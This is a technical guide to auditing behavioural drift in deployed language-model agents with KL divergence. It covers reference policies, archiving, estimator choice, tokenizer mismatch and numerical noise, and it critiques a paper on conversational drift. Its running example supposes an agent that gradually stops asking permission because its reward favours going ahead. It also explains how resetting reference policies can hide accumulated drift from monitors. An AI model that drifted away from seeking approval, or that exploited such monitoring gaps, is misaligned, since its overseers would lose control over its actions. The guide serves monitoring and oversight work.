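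For most audits of a language-model agent, the best starting point is a frozen sample of recent logs, plus a smaller fixed set of situations that covers the rare actions that would do the most harm. Each set needs its own KL divergence figure, because an average over both can hide a serious change in the smaller one. Runs in a test environment are worth adding when the agent takes many steps without supervision, because its early choices then determine most of the situations it faces.

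## Choosing the reference policy

After choosing the situations and the unit of action, the auditor must choose a reference policy to compare the agent with. On the same day, the office agent could be 0.005 nats from last month's release, 0.5 nats from the release its owner approved a year ago and 6 nats from another company's model. All three figures would be correct, because the first measures change since last month's release, the second measures change since the approved release, and the third measures how the agent differs from the other company's model.

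| Reference policy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release that passed evaluation | Does the agent still behave like the version we tested? | Goes out of date as tools and duties change |
| Model before fine-tuning | How much has fine-tuning changed? | Most of the change is intended |
| Previous release | Did this update change anything suddenly? | Misses slow drift |
| Running average of recent releases | Is the policy changing faster than usual? | Gradually forgets the starting point |
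| Stronger model told the original goal | Does the agent act as a more capable model would? | The two models differ from the start |
| Human demonstrations | Does the agent act as people did? | People's probabilities are unknown |

For most audits, the release that passed evaluation is the best choice, because somebody has checked that its behaviour is acceptable. A small divergence from it is some reason to think the test results still hold. The reference has to be the policy the testers ran. If someone edits the prompt between the test and the launch, the edit's effect on behaviour counts as drift.

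Training usually uses the model before fine-tuning as the reference, but an auditor learns less by comparing a deployed agent with that model. It may never have learned to call a tool, so a large divergence from it mostly reflects intended training. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) makes a related point about the KL penalty in training. Several groups had dropped the penalty because models naturally move far from their starting point while learning to reason step by step. The paper replies that this mostly applies to raw base models, and that staying near its own starting model was useful because that model could already reason coherently.

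Human demonstrations are a record of actions without probabilities. If h is the people's policy, the forward KL from it to the agent's policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim h}\big[-\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big] - H(h)$$

The first term is the average surprise of the human actions under the agent's probabilities, which the auditor can compute. H(h) is the entropy of the people's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. The auditor usually does not know H(h), but it does not depend on the agent, so it cancels when we compare two releases on the same demonstrations. If people asked permission 90% of the time and the agent goes from asking 80% of the time to 70%, its divergence from them rises by 0.080 nats. The auditor can therefore measure the change in divergence without knowing its initial value.

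### How a moving reference hides accumulation

If each release of a robot controller shifts the mean of a Gaussian action by 0.1 standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged, the KL divergence between neighbouring releases is half the square of the shift, or 0.005 nats. After ten such steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by one standard deviation and the divergence from the original is 0.5 nats, which is a hundred times the divergence for one step and ten times the sum of the ten single-step divergences. The total variation distance is 0.04 for one step and 0.38 between the original and the tenth release after it.

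The same thing happens with other policies as long as the steps are small. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the general approximation for a change δ in a policy's parameters:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to each parameter. Because the shift is squared, n equal steps in one direction produce a total divergence n² times that of one step, while the divergences of the individual steps add up to only n times that of one step. If the steps point in random directions, the total equals the sum on average. A total far above the sum therefore suggests to an auditor that something is pushing the releases in the same direction, such as a reward that slightly favours finishing tasks without asking.

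Using a running average as the reference keeps earlier releases in the comparison for longer than using only the previous release, but their influence still fades. In the next table, the controller's mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations per release for twenty releases and then stays constant. The running average starts at the original release. Each new release is compared with the average so far and then added to it with a weight of 20%.

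| Release | KL from the original | KL from the previous release | KL from the running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.122 |
| 30, after ten releases without change | 2.0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Divergence from a running average measures the recent speed of drift. While the controller is moving, the average follows at a constant distance, so the divergence levels off at 0.125 nats however far the controller travels. Once the controller stops, the average catches up and the divergence falls almost to zero, although the controller is still two standard deviations from where it started.

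How fast a policy has changed recently can still be worth knowing. In *CPGD*, Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with images, without a fixed reference. Several standard training methods collapsed partway through, and adding a penalty on divergence from the preceding policy kept one of them stable. Comparing a policy with the previous release is similarly useful in an audit because it shows which update caused a sudden change, but it doesn't limit total drift.

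### Why training runs reset their reference

Developers of reasoning models often update the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, explains that training can last thousands of steps and take the policy far from its starting point. The developers periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy to let the model explore while keeping training stable.

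*Scaling Up RL* describes the same practice for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, the KL penalty could come to dominate the objective, and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell or levelled off, the team did a "hard reset", replacing the reference with a recent snapshot and restarting the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates. One reset followed a sharp drop in competitive programming scores, and performance then recovered. It is hard to say how much the new reference contributed, because each reset also restarted the optimiser and some stages brought in new data or a changed reward.

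Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, naming DeepSeek's method and a similar one, ProRL, as examples of resetting. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most about six attempts, on average, to produce the best response. With a fixed reference, the policy can get close to the best achievable reward only if the penalty is weak. But a weak penalty also lets the policy move towards mediocre responses first. The probability of the best response then becomes exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising, and training stalls. With resets, the penalty can be strong, because the policy only has to improve a little before the reference is updated. The failure is a constructed worst case, and their guarantees for resetting cover a simplified kind of model that learns on top of frozen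 features. But the mechanism is the same as in the Gaussian example, where many small steps add up to a large change.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an exact version of this accumulation. If training maximises a reward r minus β times the reverse KL, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Making that policy the new reference and training again multiplies by the same factor once more, so after k rounds

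$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{k\, r(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is also the best policy for a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. Suppose the office agent's reward is 1 point higher when it goes ahead without asking permission, and β is 5. Each round then moves the policy only 0.002 to 0.005 nats from the previous one. After ten rounds, the agent asks permission 55% of the time instead of 90%, and its policy is 0.41 nats from the original reference. A single round with β set to 0.5 would have produced the same policy, but the developer would probably have noticed how weak the penalty was.

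The equivalence holds only if every round runs to its optimum, and in the paper's experiments resetting did better than weakening the penalty, though not in every case. When a one-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, a separate judging model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. For the largest Qwen model on the same task, the figures were 82.0% with resets and 82.5% with the best fixed penalty. On general instructions, a fixed penalty beat resets for two of three model sizes.

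Resetting the reference policy may well be good training practice, but it makes the KL figures in a training log hard to use as evidence about drift. The figure returns to zero at each reset, so it can stay below a modest limit throughout a run even if the final model is far from the original. An auditor should ask for the divergence of the final model from the original one.

### Renewing the reference after an approved change

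A fixed reference also causes trouble when the owner changes the agent on purpose. Suppose the owner decides that the office agent asks too often and approves a release that asks 60% of the time instead of 90%. The reverse KL from the old reference is now 0.311 nats, all of it intended. If the agent later moves to asking 65% of the time without approval, the reverse KL falls to 0.227 nats, even though the agent has drifted from its approved behaviour.

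The approved release should become the reference for routine monitoring, provided that it has passed the same evaluation as the release it replaces. The auditor should freeze the exact version that the testers ran. If the auditor copies the version in service a few months later, any drift in those months becomes part of the baseline.

Only a decision about the agent's behaviour justifies renewing the reference policy; a high KL does not. In training, resetting the reference when the KL jumps makes sense because the aim is to keep the model learning. An auditor who did the same would erase the measured drift and the warning it gave. Changes that nobody decided on, such as a provider's switch to lower numerical precision, should count as drift until someone has tested the result.

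Even a careful owner can approve ten small changes that add up to one they would have refused. The original reference should therefore stay in the archive, and each request for approval should show the divergence from both the current reference and the original. When the reference changes, the auditor should also run the old and new references on the same situations and record the KL between them in both directions. These values mark the break in the series, but adding them to later ones does not give a total.

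When an agent gets a new tool, the reference policy has to be renewed, because the reverse KL from the old reference is infinite as soon as the agent uses the tool. The old reference is still useful for decisions the agent already faced before it had the tool. For example, the auditor can compare how often each version of the agent asks permission before sending an email, and report the use of the new tool separately.

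### What to archive, and what to do when a provider withdraws the model

To run a reference again in two years, the auditor needs everything that affected its probabilities. For a language-model agent this includes:

- the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, or the exact dated model name if a provider holds the weights;
- the system prompt, with the template that fills in dates, user details and retrieved documents;
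- the tool names, descriptions and argument formats as the model reads them, since these are part of its input;
- the temperature, any cut-offs for improbable tokens, the length limit and the output filters;
- the serving software with its version, numerical precision and type of hardware, because rounding differences can change a probability.

An archived reference policy may no longer run when someone tries to restore it. A simple check is to score a few hundred fixed replies with the reference on the day of archiving, save the log-probabilities, and score the same replies again after restoring it. Differences larger than the noise floor mean that the restored policy is not the one that passed evaluation.

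The saved replies are useful even when the old model cannot be run. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) uses them in training, storing each reply with the log-probabilities that the policy gave its tokens at the time. To see how far the policy has moved since, the method scores the stored tokens with the current model in a single pass, without generating anything or running the old model. An auditor can estimate the forward KL by averaging the old log-probability minus the new one over many stored replies. The reverse KL is harder to obtain because it needs the old model's probabilities for new replies.

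To decide whether a group of stored responses is too old to train on, Park and Chang average the squared differences instead of using this plain average. Within a group, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the plain differences can cancel even when the policy has changed a good deal. The average of the squares is a useful second figure when the stored sample is small, though it is not a KL divergence.

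A customer who rents a model through an API cannot save the weights, and providers sometimes withdraw models. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API at that time. Choosing a dated version prevents silent updates, but it does not keep the model available. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email posted by a customer, lists dated versions that will be shut down on 23 July 2026, including a computer-use model with the date 11 March 2025 in its name. A reference policy based on that model would have lasted about sixteen months.

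The auditor usually has some time to act before a model is shut down. In OpenAI's documentation, a "deprecated" model is due to be retired, but customers can still use it until the shutdown date. One image model listed there had six months between notice and shutdown. During that period the auditor should run the old model many times on every frozen situation and save the full replies, the coded decisions and whatever log-probabilities the provider returns. If the agent asks 90% of the time in a situation, 200 runs give an observed rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The auditor should also run the intended successor on the same situations and put it through the full evaluation before it becomes the new reference.

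After the shutdown, the auditor can still use the saved decisions for comparisons, but only in the situations they thought to include. If nobody saved any decisions, ordinary logs may give a rough picture of the old behaviour, though they also reflect what customers were asking at the time. If there are no logs either, the honest course is to start a new baseline and record that any earlier drift is unknown. An organisation that needs the same reference for many years would do better with a model whose weights it can keep.

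### GPT-4.1 as the reference in *Drift No More?*

GPT-4.1 is also the reference policy in *Drift No More?*, the most direct attempt so far to track KL from a stronger model through a conversation. The paper claims that drift settles at a stable level that reminders can lower. One part of the study is an eight-turn rewriting task. The model has to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while later turns ask for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. The other part uses τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations about shop orders and flights. The models under test play the customer, who has a profile and a goal, and the service agent's replies stay the same for every model.

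The researchers computed the test model's reverse KL from GPT-4.1 at each turn. In some τ-bench runs, they restated the goal to the test model at turns 4 and 7. They also had another OpenAI model, o1, score each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile and goal. The table gives averages over all turns.

| Model playing the customer | KL without reminders | KL with reminders | Change | Score without | Score with |
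|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders seem to have helped. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns may be larger. The two measures are not independent, however. The scoring prompt includes the GPT-4.1 reply for o1 to compare against, so a reply may score well partly because it resembles that one. A third measure, similarity of meaning to the reference reply, fell slightly for two of the three models.

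The absolute KL values are a poor measure of drift, because a KL of 6 nats includes the gap that already existed between the test model and GPT-4.1. Subtracting the first turn's value does not solve the problem, since KL divergences cannot be added or subtracted in this way. The researchers acknowledge that a different reference could give different estimates, and say they are interested in relative drift.

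The paper also does not explain how it matched tokens between models when computing the figures. LLaMA, Qwen and GPT-4.1 split text into different tokens, but the KL between two next-token distributions requires a common list. The matching method could change the figures a great deal. For example, a program might give any token missing from GPT-4.1's list a probability of one in ten billion, to avoid an infinite result. If half of LLaMA's probability falls on one such token, that position alone contributes about 11 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergences in τ-bench were only 0.21 to 0.25, about a third of the maximum, which would fit a KL that comes mostly from tokens to which the reference gives almost no probability.

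Comparing GPT-4.1 with itself should show the noise floor, but the paper gives three values for it: below 0.05 over ten turns in the text, about 0.7 in the plot for the rewriting task, and 1.8 in a fitted model of the same task. The measurement is very precise if the true value is 0.05, but if it is 1.8, the noise is larger than any of the reductions in the table above, although those come from the other task.

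The evidence for a stable level comes from a regression. For each model in the rewriting task, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, as a function of its current value D:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has drifted too far, and −a/b as the level at which its drift settles.

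| Model | Condition | Slope b | Settling level | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.626 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.494 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.278 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.723 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.538 |

But a slope of −1 is exactly what we would see with no restoring force at all. Suppose the divergence at every turn is a constant c plus fresh random noise e that has nothing to do with the turn before. Then

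$$D_{t+1} - D_t = c - D_t + e_{t+1}$$

The slope is −1 and the settling level is c. The R², the share of the variation that the line explains, is one half, because the change contains two equally large noise terms and D accounts for one of them. Similarly, the roll of a die after a six is lower on average, though nothing is pulling the die back. Two of the three runs without reminders have slopes within 0.05 of −1 and an R² of 0.494.

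The other slopes are also compatible with this explanation. The paper's rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce, which suggests that each line was fitted to the seven changes in a single eight-turn series. If so, the published R² values imply standard errors between about 0.4 and 1.0, and all six slopes lie within one and a half standard errors of −1. A real restoring force of the kind the paper describes would give a slope between −1 and 0. A slope of −0.3, for example, would mean that 70% of a disturbance remains in the next turn. Taken literally, the slope of −2.444 would mean that every disturbance changes sign and grows by 44% per turn, which contradicts the paper's condition for stability. Reminders also did not always lower the settling level, which rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger LLaMA model.

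The only finding that still holds is that the divergence did not grow steadily over eight turns. This counts against the idea that drift must build up with every turn, at least in short conversations. It gives no reason to expect that an agent pushed away from its baseline behaviour will return to it, and it does not cover agents that work for hundreds of steps.

A better test of drift within a conversation would use the model as its own reference. The auditor would give one copy of the model the conversation unchanged, give another copy the same conversation with the original goal restated at the end, and compute the KL divergence between their distributions over the next reply. Both copies have the same token vocabulary, and differences between models can't affect the result. Restating the goal will change the probabilities a little even in the first turn, so drift would appear as growth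 in the divergence over later turns.

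## Estimating the divergence when both policies' probabilities are available

An auditor who can run both policies can look up the probability that either one gives to any reply. They still can't calculate the divergence over whole replies directly, because the formula sums over every possible text. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that there are infinitely many texts and that we should not expect an efficient exact method for models of this kind. The auditor therefore estimates the divergence from a sample of replies. A poor estimator may need twenty times as many samples as a good one, or give a figure that is far too low.

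### The basic procedure

1. Let the current policy write several replies to each frozen situation, with its deployed prompt, tools and sampling settings.
2. Score every reply under both policies. Scoring means feeding the finished text to a model and reading off the probability it would have given to each token. Apply each policy's own prompt, temperature and cut-offs here too.
3. For each reply, add up the current log-probabilities minus the reference log-probabilities. Include the token that ends the reply, but leave out tool results and customer messages, which the policy did not write.
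4. Average these log ratios over the replies to each situation, then over the situations with the chosen weights.
5. Resample the situations to find the uncertainty.

Developers follow the first four steps during training, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows the sampling and scoring in a few lines of code. The scores are for text before any output filter is applied, so developers need to compare the share of blocked replies separately.

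The last step, computing a confidence interval, is easy to get wrong. Suppose the auditor has 200 situations with ten replies each. They draw 200 situations at random from the original list, allowing repeats and keeping each situation's ten replies together, and recompute the average. They repeat this at least a thousand times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

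Resampling tokens or replies instead of situations would make the result look too precise, because replies to the same situation tend to drift by similar amounts. Suppose the true divergence varies between situations with a standard deviation of 4 nats, and the log ratios of replies to one situation vary with a standard deviation of 3 nats. With 200 situations and ten replies each, the standard error of the average is 0.29 nats. Treating the 2,000 replies as independent gives 0.11, and treating their million tokens as independent would usually give even less. For the same reason, adding situations reduces the error more than adding replies per situation. With 400 situations and five replies each, the standard error falls to 0.21 for the same number of replies.

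The fixed set of dangerous situations is an exception. The auditor chose those situations deliberately, and they do not represent a larger population, so the uncertainty comes only from the replies. The auditor should therefore resample replies within each situation.

### Three formulas for a single sample

For an action that the current policy has taken, let r = π0(a|s)/π(a|s), the reference probability divided by the current one. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three quantities that the auditor could average over the samples:

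$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

The first, k₁, is the log ratio used in the procedure above. We call k₂ the squared log ratio and k₃ the corrected log ratio. The table applies all three estimators to the permission example, where the agent used to ask 90% of the time and now asks 80%. With only two actions, we can compute the exact sum without sampling, and the last row gives it for comparison.

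| Estimator | Value when the agent asks | Value when it goes ahead | Long-run average | Decisions needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio, k₁ | −0.118 | 0.693 | 0.0444 | 5,300 |
| Squared log ratio, k₂ | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.0536 | 440 |
| Corrected log ratio, k₃ | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.0444 | 280 |
| Exact sum | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 1 |

The log ratio is correct on average but very noisy. A sample of ten decisions gives a negative estimate 38% of the time, although the true divergence can't be negative. An auditor should report a negative estimate unchanged, because replacing it with zero would make the average over many audits too high.

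The corrected log ratio removes most of this noise by adding r − 1, which is high when the log ratio is low, so their fluctuations largely cancel. The average of r over the current policy's actions is exactly 1, because π cancels and the reference probabilities add up to one, so adding r − 1 does not change the expected result. The corrected value is also never negative, since ln r cannot exceed r − 1.

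The squared log ratio is less noisy too, but in this example it converges to a value 21% too high. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that its error is smaller than the plain log ratio's in small samples but larger in large ones, where the noise averages out and only the bias remains. In the permission example, its error becomes the larger of the two at about 1,100 decisions. There is little reason to use it for measurement when the corrected version is available.

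The corrected log ratio is an unbiased estimate of the divergence when the samples come from the current policy and that policy can still take every action the reference takes. Some papers call it biased. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), for example, uses the term for the estimator's gradient, which determines how a training step changes the policy. An audit needs only the estimate's value.

The correction helps most when drift is small. Halving a small change in the policy roughly halves the log ratios but quarters the divergence, so the noise in the plain log ratio doubles relative to the divergence. Reaching a 10% standard error with the plain log ratio takes roughly 200/KL samples, with KL in nats. Schulman compared the estimators on two Gaussian distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of one log ratio was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for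 the corrected version, so a 10% standard error would take about 40,000 samples without the correction and 200 with it. At 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value, so the advantage had nearly gone. The bias of the squared log ratio rose from 0.2% at 0.005 nats to 25% at 0.5 nats.

### Summing exactly over the next token

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token before it picks one, and the log ratio throws away all but one of these probabilities. Amini and colleagues propose using all of them. The current policy still writes a reply y, but at each position the auditor computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, then adds up the results:

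$$\hat D(y) = \sum_t \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a \mid s_t)}$$

Here s_t includes the text written so far. The only remaining randomness is in which texts the policy reaches. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and it takes little extra computation because both models already produce the full distributions.

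The exact sum can sometimes have a higher variance than the log ratio, although Amini and colleagues claim that it never can. Suppose the current agent opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and always continues each opening in the same way. The reference opened with "Sure" 25% of the time and always continued as the current agent does. It opened with "Certainly" 75% of the time but continued as the current agent does on only a third of those occasions. Each complete reply now has a probability of 50%, against 25% under the reference, so the log ratio is always ln 2, or 0.69. The exact sum also averages 0.69, but it is 0.14 for the "Sure" reply and 1.24 for the "Certainly" reply. The log ratio doesn't vary because the differences at the first and second steps happen to cancel. Such cancellation is probably uncommon in real models, and the exact sum is still the best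 default.

Storage can be a problem if the auditor saves the reference's distributions instead of rerunning the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per probability, a million positions take up 400 gigabytes. *EMA Policy Gradient* describes a version for training that needs less memory and also works here. It sums exactly over the k most probable tokens, draws one token at random from the rest, and weights that token's log ratio by the token's probability under the current policy divided by the probability of drawing it. On average, this weighted term equals the tail's contribution to the sum, so the estimate is unbiased, which it would not be if the tail were dropped.

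### The GPT-2 test and the failure at large drift

Amini and colleagues tested these estimators on a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that had already been trained on film reviews. They trained it further to write positive reviews and estimated its KL divergence from the earlier version. They used 512 opening fragments of two to eight tokens as prompts and generated 4,000 continuations for each. The table gives the average estimate, and its standard deviation when the auditor uses one, five or ten continuations per prompt.

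| Estimator | Average in nats | SD with 1 | SD with 5 | SD with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Corrected log ratio | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Corrected, with a tuned weight | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Exact sum | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The exact sum cut the standard deviation by about a third, so it needs roughly half as many samples for the same precision. The plain log ratio also did well. If these standard deviations describe averages over all 512 prompts, as the caption suggests, the log ratio of a single continuation has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, only half the divergence. The corrected log ratio, which was by far the best single-sample formula in the permission example, was sixteen times as noisy as the plain one. Tuning the weight on r − 1 to minimise the variance removed this extra noise but gave no visible improvement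 over the plain log ratio.

The corrected log ratio fails here because r can be enormous. Suppose the office agent used to go ahead without asking 10% of the time and now does so once in 10,000 decisions. The reverse KL is 0.105 nats. The corrected log ratio is 0.005 when the agent asks. In the one decision in 10,000 when it goes ahead, r is 1,000 and the corrected log ratio is 992, so almost all of the average comes from that rare decision. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the divergence takes about 45 decisions with the plain log ratio and about 900,000 with the corrected one. An audit of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing the rare action, in which case the corrected estimate is a twentieth of the true divergence.

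In the film reviews, the rare samples were negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the retrained model hardly ever did. The corrected estimate was therefore least stable for neutral and negative prompts. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r, but a sample with too few negative reviews would also lower it.

If the agent now never goes ahead, the corrected log ratio is 0.005 in every sample, while the true divergence is still 0.105. More sampling does not fix the error, and the wrong figure looks reliable because every sample gives the same value. The estimate is wrong because r no longer averages 1 when the current policy gives zero probability to something the reference policy sometimes does. This can happen after someone removes a tool, or when the current policy's sampler discards improbable tokens.

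The noise in the estimate also depends on whether the auditor applies the correction to each token or to the whole reply. Amini and colleagues applied it to the whole text, where r is a product of many token ratios. If the 500-token reply has a drift of 0.01 nats per token, spread evenly, and the log ratios are normally distributed, the total drift is 5 nats. For a single reply, the standard deviation is then about 3 nats for the plain log ratio, 150 for the whole-reply correction, and 0.3 for the sum of separately corrected tokens. Real drift tends to be concentrated in a few tokens, so the actual gain from correcting each token will be smaller, and one token with a very large r can still ruin the estimate.

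For most audits, the exact sum should be the main estimate, and the plain log ratio on the same replies should be a check. Both estimate the same quantity, so a gap much larger than their combined uncertainty suggests a bug, such as scoring at the wrong temperature.

### Reusing stored replies

Generating new replies is often the slowest part of an audit, especially for an agent with tools. Replies from an older policy π_old can stand in for new ones if the auditor weights each reply by how much more or less likely it has become:

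$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[ w(y)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \Big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Importance weighting estimates the divergence by reweighting stored decisions. In the permission example, if the stored decisions come from the reference policy, each decision to ask gets a weight of 0.89, because the agent now asks less often, and each decision to go ahead gets a weight of 2. The method needs about 10,100 stored decisions to match the accuracy of 5,300 new ones.

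Long replies are much worse, because the weight of a whole reply is also a product over its tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes the high variance of these weights for long sequences. The usual check is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the old and current policies are 5 nats apart per reply and the log ratios are normally distributed, 100,000 old replies are about as informative as five new ones.

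Training code often weights each token separately or skips the weights. Separate token weights are far more stable, but the earlier part of each reply still comes from the old policy. The result is the divergence averaged over the old policy's situations, as in a replay of logs, and the auditor should label it as such. Using the corrected log ratio on old replies without weights is harder to defend. According to PyTorch's documentation for a function that computes it, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result on tokens from any source other than the policy being measured "no longer estimates either KL divergence".

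When the stored replies come from the reference, the auditor can estimate the forward KL without weights by averaging ln(π0/π), as with the archived replies described earlier. The corrected version averages ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π/π0 is the inverse ratio. In the permission example, estimating the forward KL of 0.0367 takes about 4,400 reference decisions with the log ratio and 600 with the correction. For the exact sum, the auditor weights the log ratios at each position by the reference's probabilities. The corrected version again becomes unstable at large drift, this time because of actions that the current policy takes often and the reference rarely took.

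Schulman also gives the formula r ln r − (r − 1), with r as before, for estimating the forward KL from the current policy's samples alone. This avoids generating new replies from the reference policy, but the current policy's samples contain few examples of what it has stopped doing. Detecting those losses is the main reason to measure the forward KL, so using new or archived reference replies is safer.

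A finite estimate does not prove the true divergence is finite. If the agent uses a tool the baseline policy never uses, but only once in 10,000 decisions, most samples of 1,000 decisions will not include it, and their log ratios will look ordinary. The exact sum is more likely to detect the tool because it includes every token the current policy might have chosen at each position.

### When the policies use different tokens

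Releases of one model usually share a list of tokens, but different model families usually do not, as in the comparisons with GPT-4.1 in *Drift No More?*. Suppose the current model writes "permission" as one token with probability 0.4, and the reference splits it into "per" (probability 0.5) and "mission" (probability 0.8 after "per"). Both give the word a probability of 0.4, but a program that looks for the single token in the reference's list will report a large divergence where there is none.

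When the two models use different tokenizers, the auditor can compare the probabilities they assign to the text of the whole reply. The auditor splits the finished reply with each model's own tokenizer, adds up that model's log-probabilities, and subtracts one total from the other. This gives the plain log ratio for the whole reply, but the exact sum over next tokens and the correction for each token aren't available. The result should be in nats per reply or per character, not per token, because the same reply may be 500 tokens long for one model and 560 for the other.

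The totals are slightly inexact because most texts can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model could also produce "permission" letter by letter, and its full probability for the word is the sum over all possible splits. Scoring only the standard split therefore slightly underestimates the text's probability. Underestimating the reference policy's probability raises the estimated divergence, while underestimating the current policy's probability lowers it. The effect is probably small for ordinary prose, but it could matter for code, rare names or unusual spacing.

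Tool calls and end-of-reply markers need more care because each model family formats them differently. The auditor can translate both formats into a common record, such as the tool's name and arguments. If they cannot match the probabilities of these records, they can count how often each policy makes each kind of call. Even two releases of one model can have this problem if the newer one has an added token to mark a new kind of tool call, since the older one has no probability for it.

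### Rounding when the policies are nearly equal

When two policies are almost the same, the divergence is a small difference between much larger numbers, and rounding errors can hide it. Near −5, neighbouring values in the common 16-bit format BF16 are 0.03 apart, so storing log-probabilities in this format can introduce errors larger than a drift of 0.01 nats per token. These errors partly average out, but they are unnecessary, since storing log-probabilities in the 32-bit format FP32 reduces the spacing there to less than a millionth.

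Even in FP32, the positive and negative terms of the exact sum nearly cancel, and what remains may be mostly rounding error. Amos recommends adding r − 1 to each log ratio inside the sum, which turns every term into π(r − 1 − ln r) and leaves the total unchanged. No term is then negative, so nothing cancels between tokens. For very small log ratios, the program should compute r − 1 − ln r from a series, because direct subtraction would lose digits again.

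Amos also recommends subtracting the two models' raw scores before normalising them, since separately rounded log-probabilities can be identical even when the policies differ. These formulas are meant for nearly equal policies. Some can overflow when the policies are far apart, so a program needs to switch to the ordinary sum for large log ratios. In 64-bit arithmetic, the ordinary sum is accurate enough for most audits, provided that the models' scores are accurate.

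### Measuring the noise floor

The scores can vary even when the policy has not changed, because computers round after each addition, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. This should produce the same answer every time, but it produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

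The main cause was the load on the server. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the additions. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. Fixing the order makes the run slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26, which may be too slow for a busy service but is acceptable for an audit.

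At a temperature of zero, a tiny change in probability can switch a token, which can change the rest of the answer, so eighty different answers do not mean that the policy changed much. Probabilities measure the noise better than finished texts do. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) similarly compares settings by how much the probability of the same token fluctuates.

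Differences between software packages also add noise. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, generated replies with vLLM, a program for fast text generation, and scored them with Hugging Face Transformers, a library that developers often use for training. Both programs used identical weights and BF16. The table gives the average log ratio per token and the total over a 500-token reply.

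| Model | Nats per token | After matching the rounding in three places | Nats per 500-token reply, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 0.00049 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00074 | 0.00068 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00038 | 0.00033 | 0.19 |

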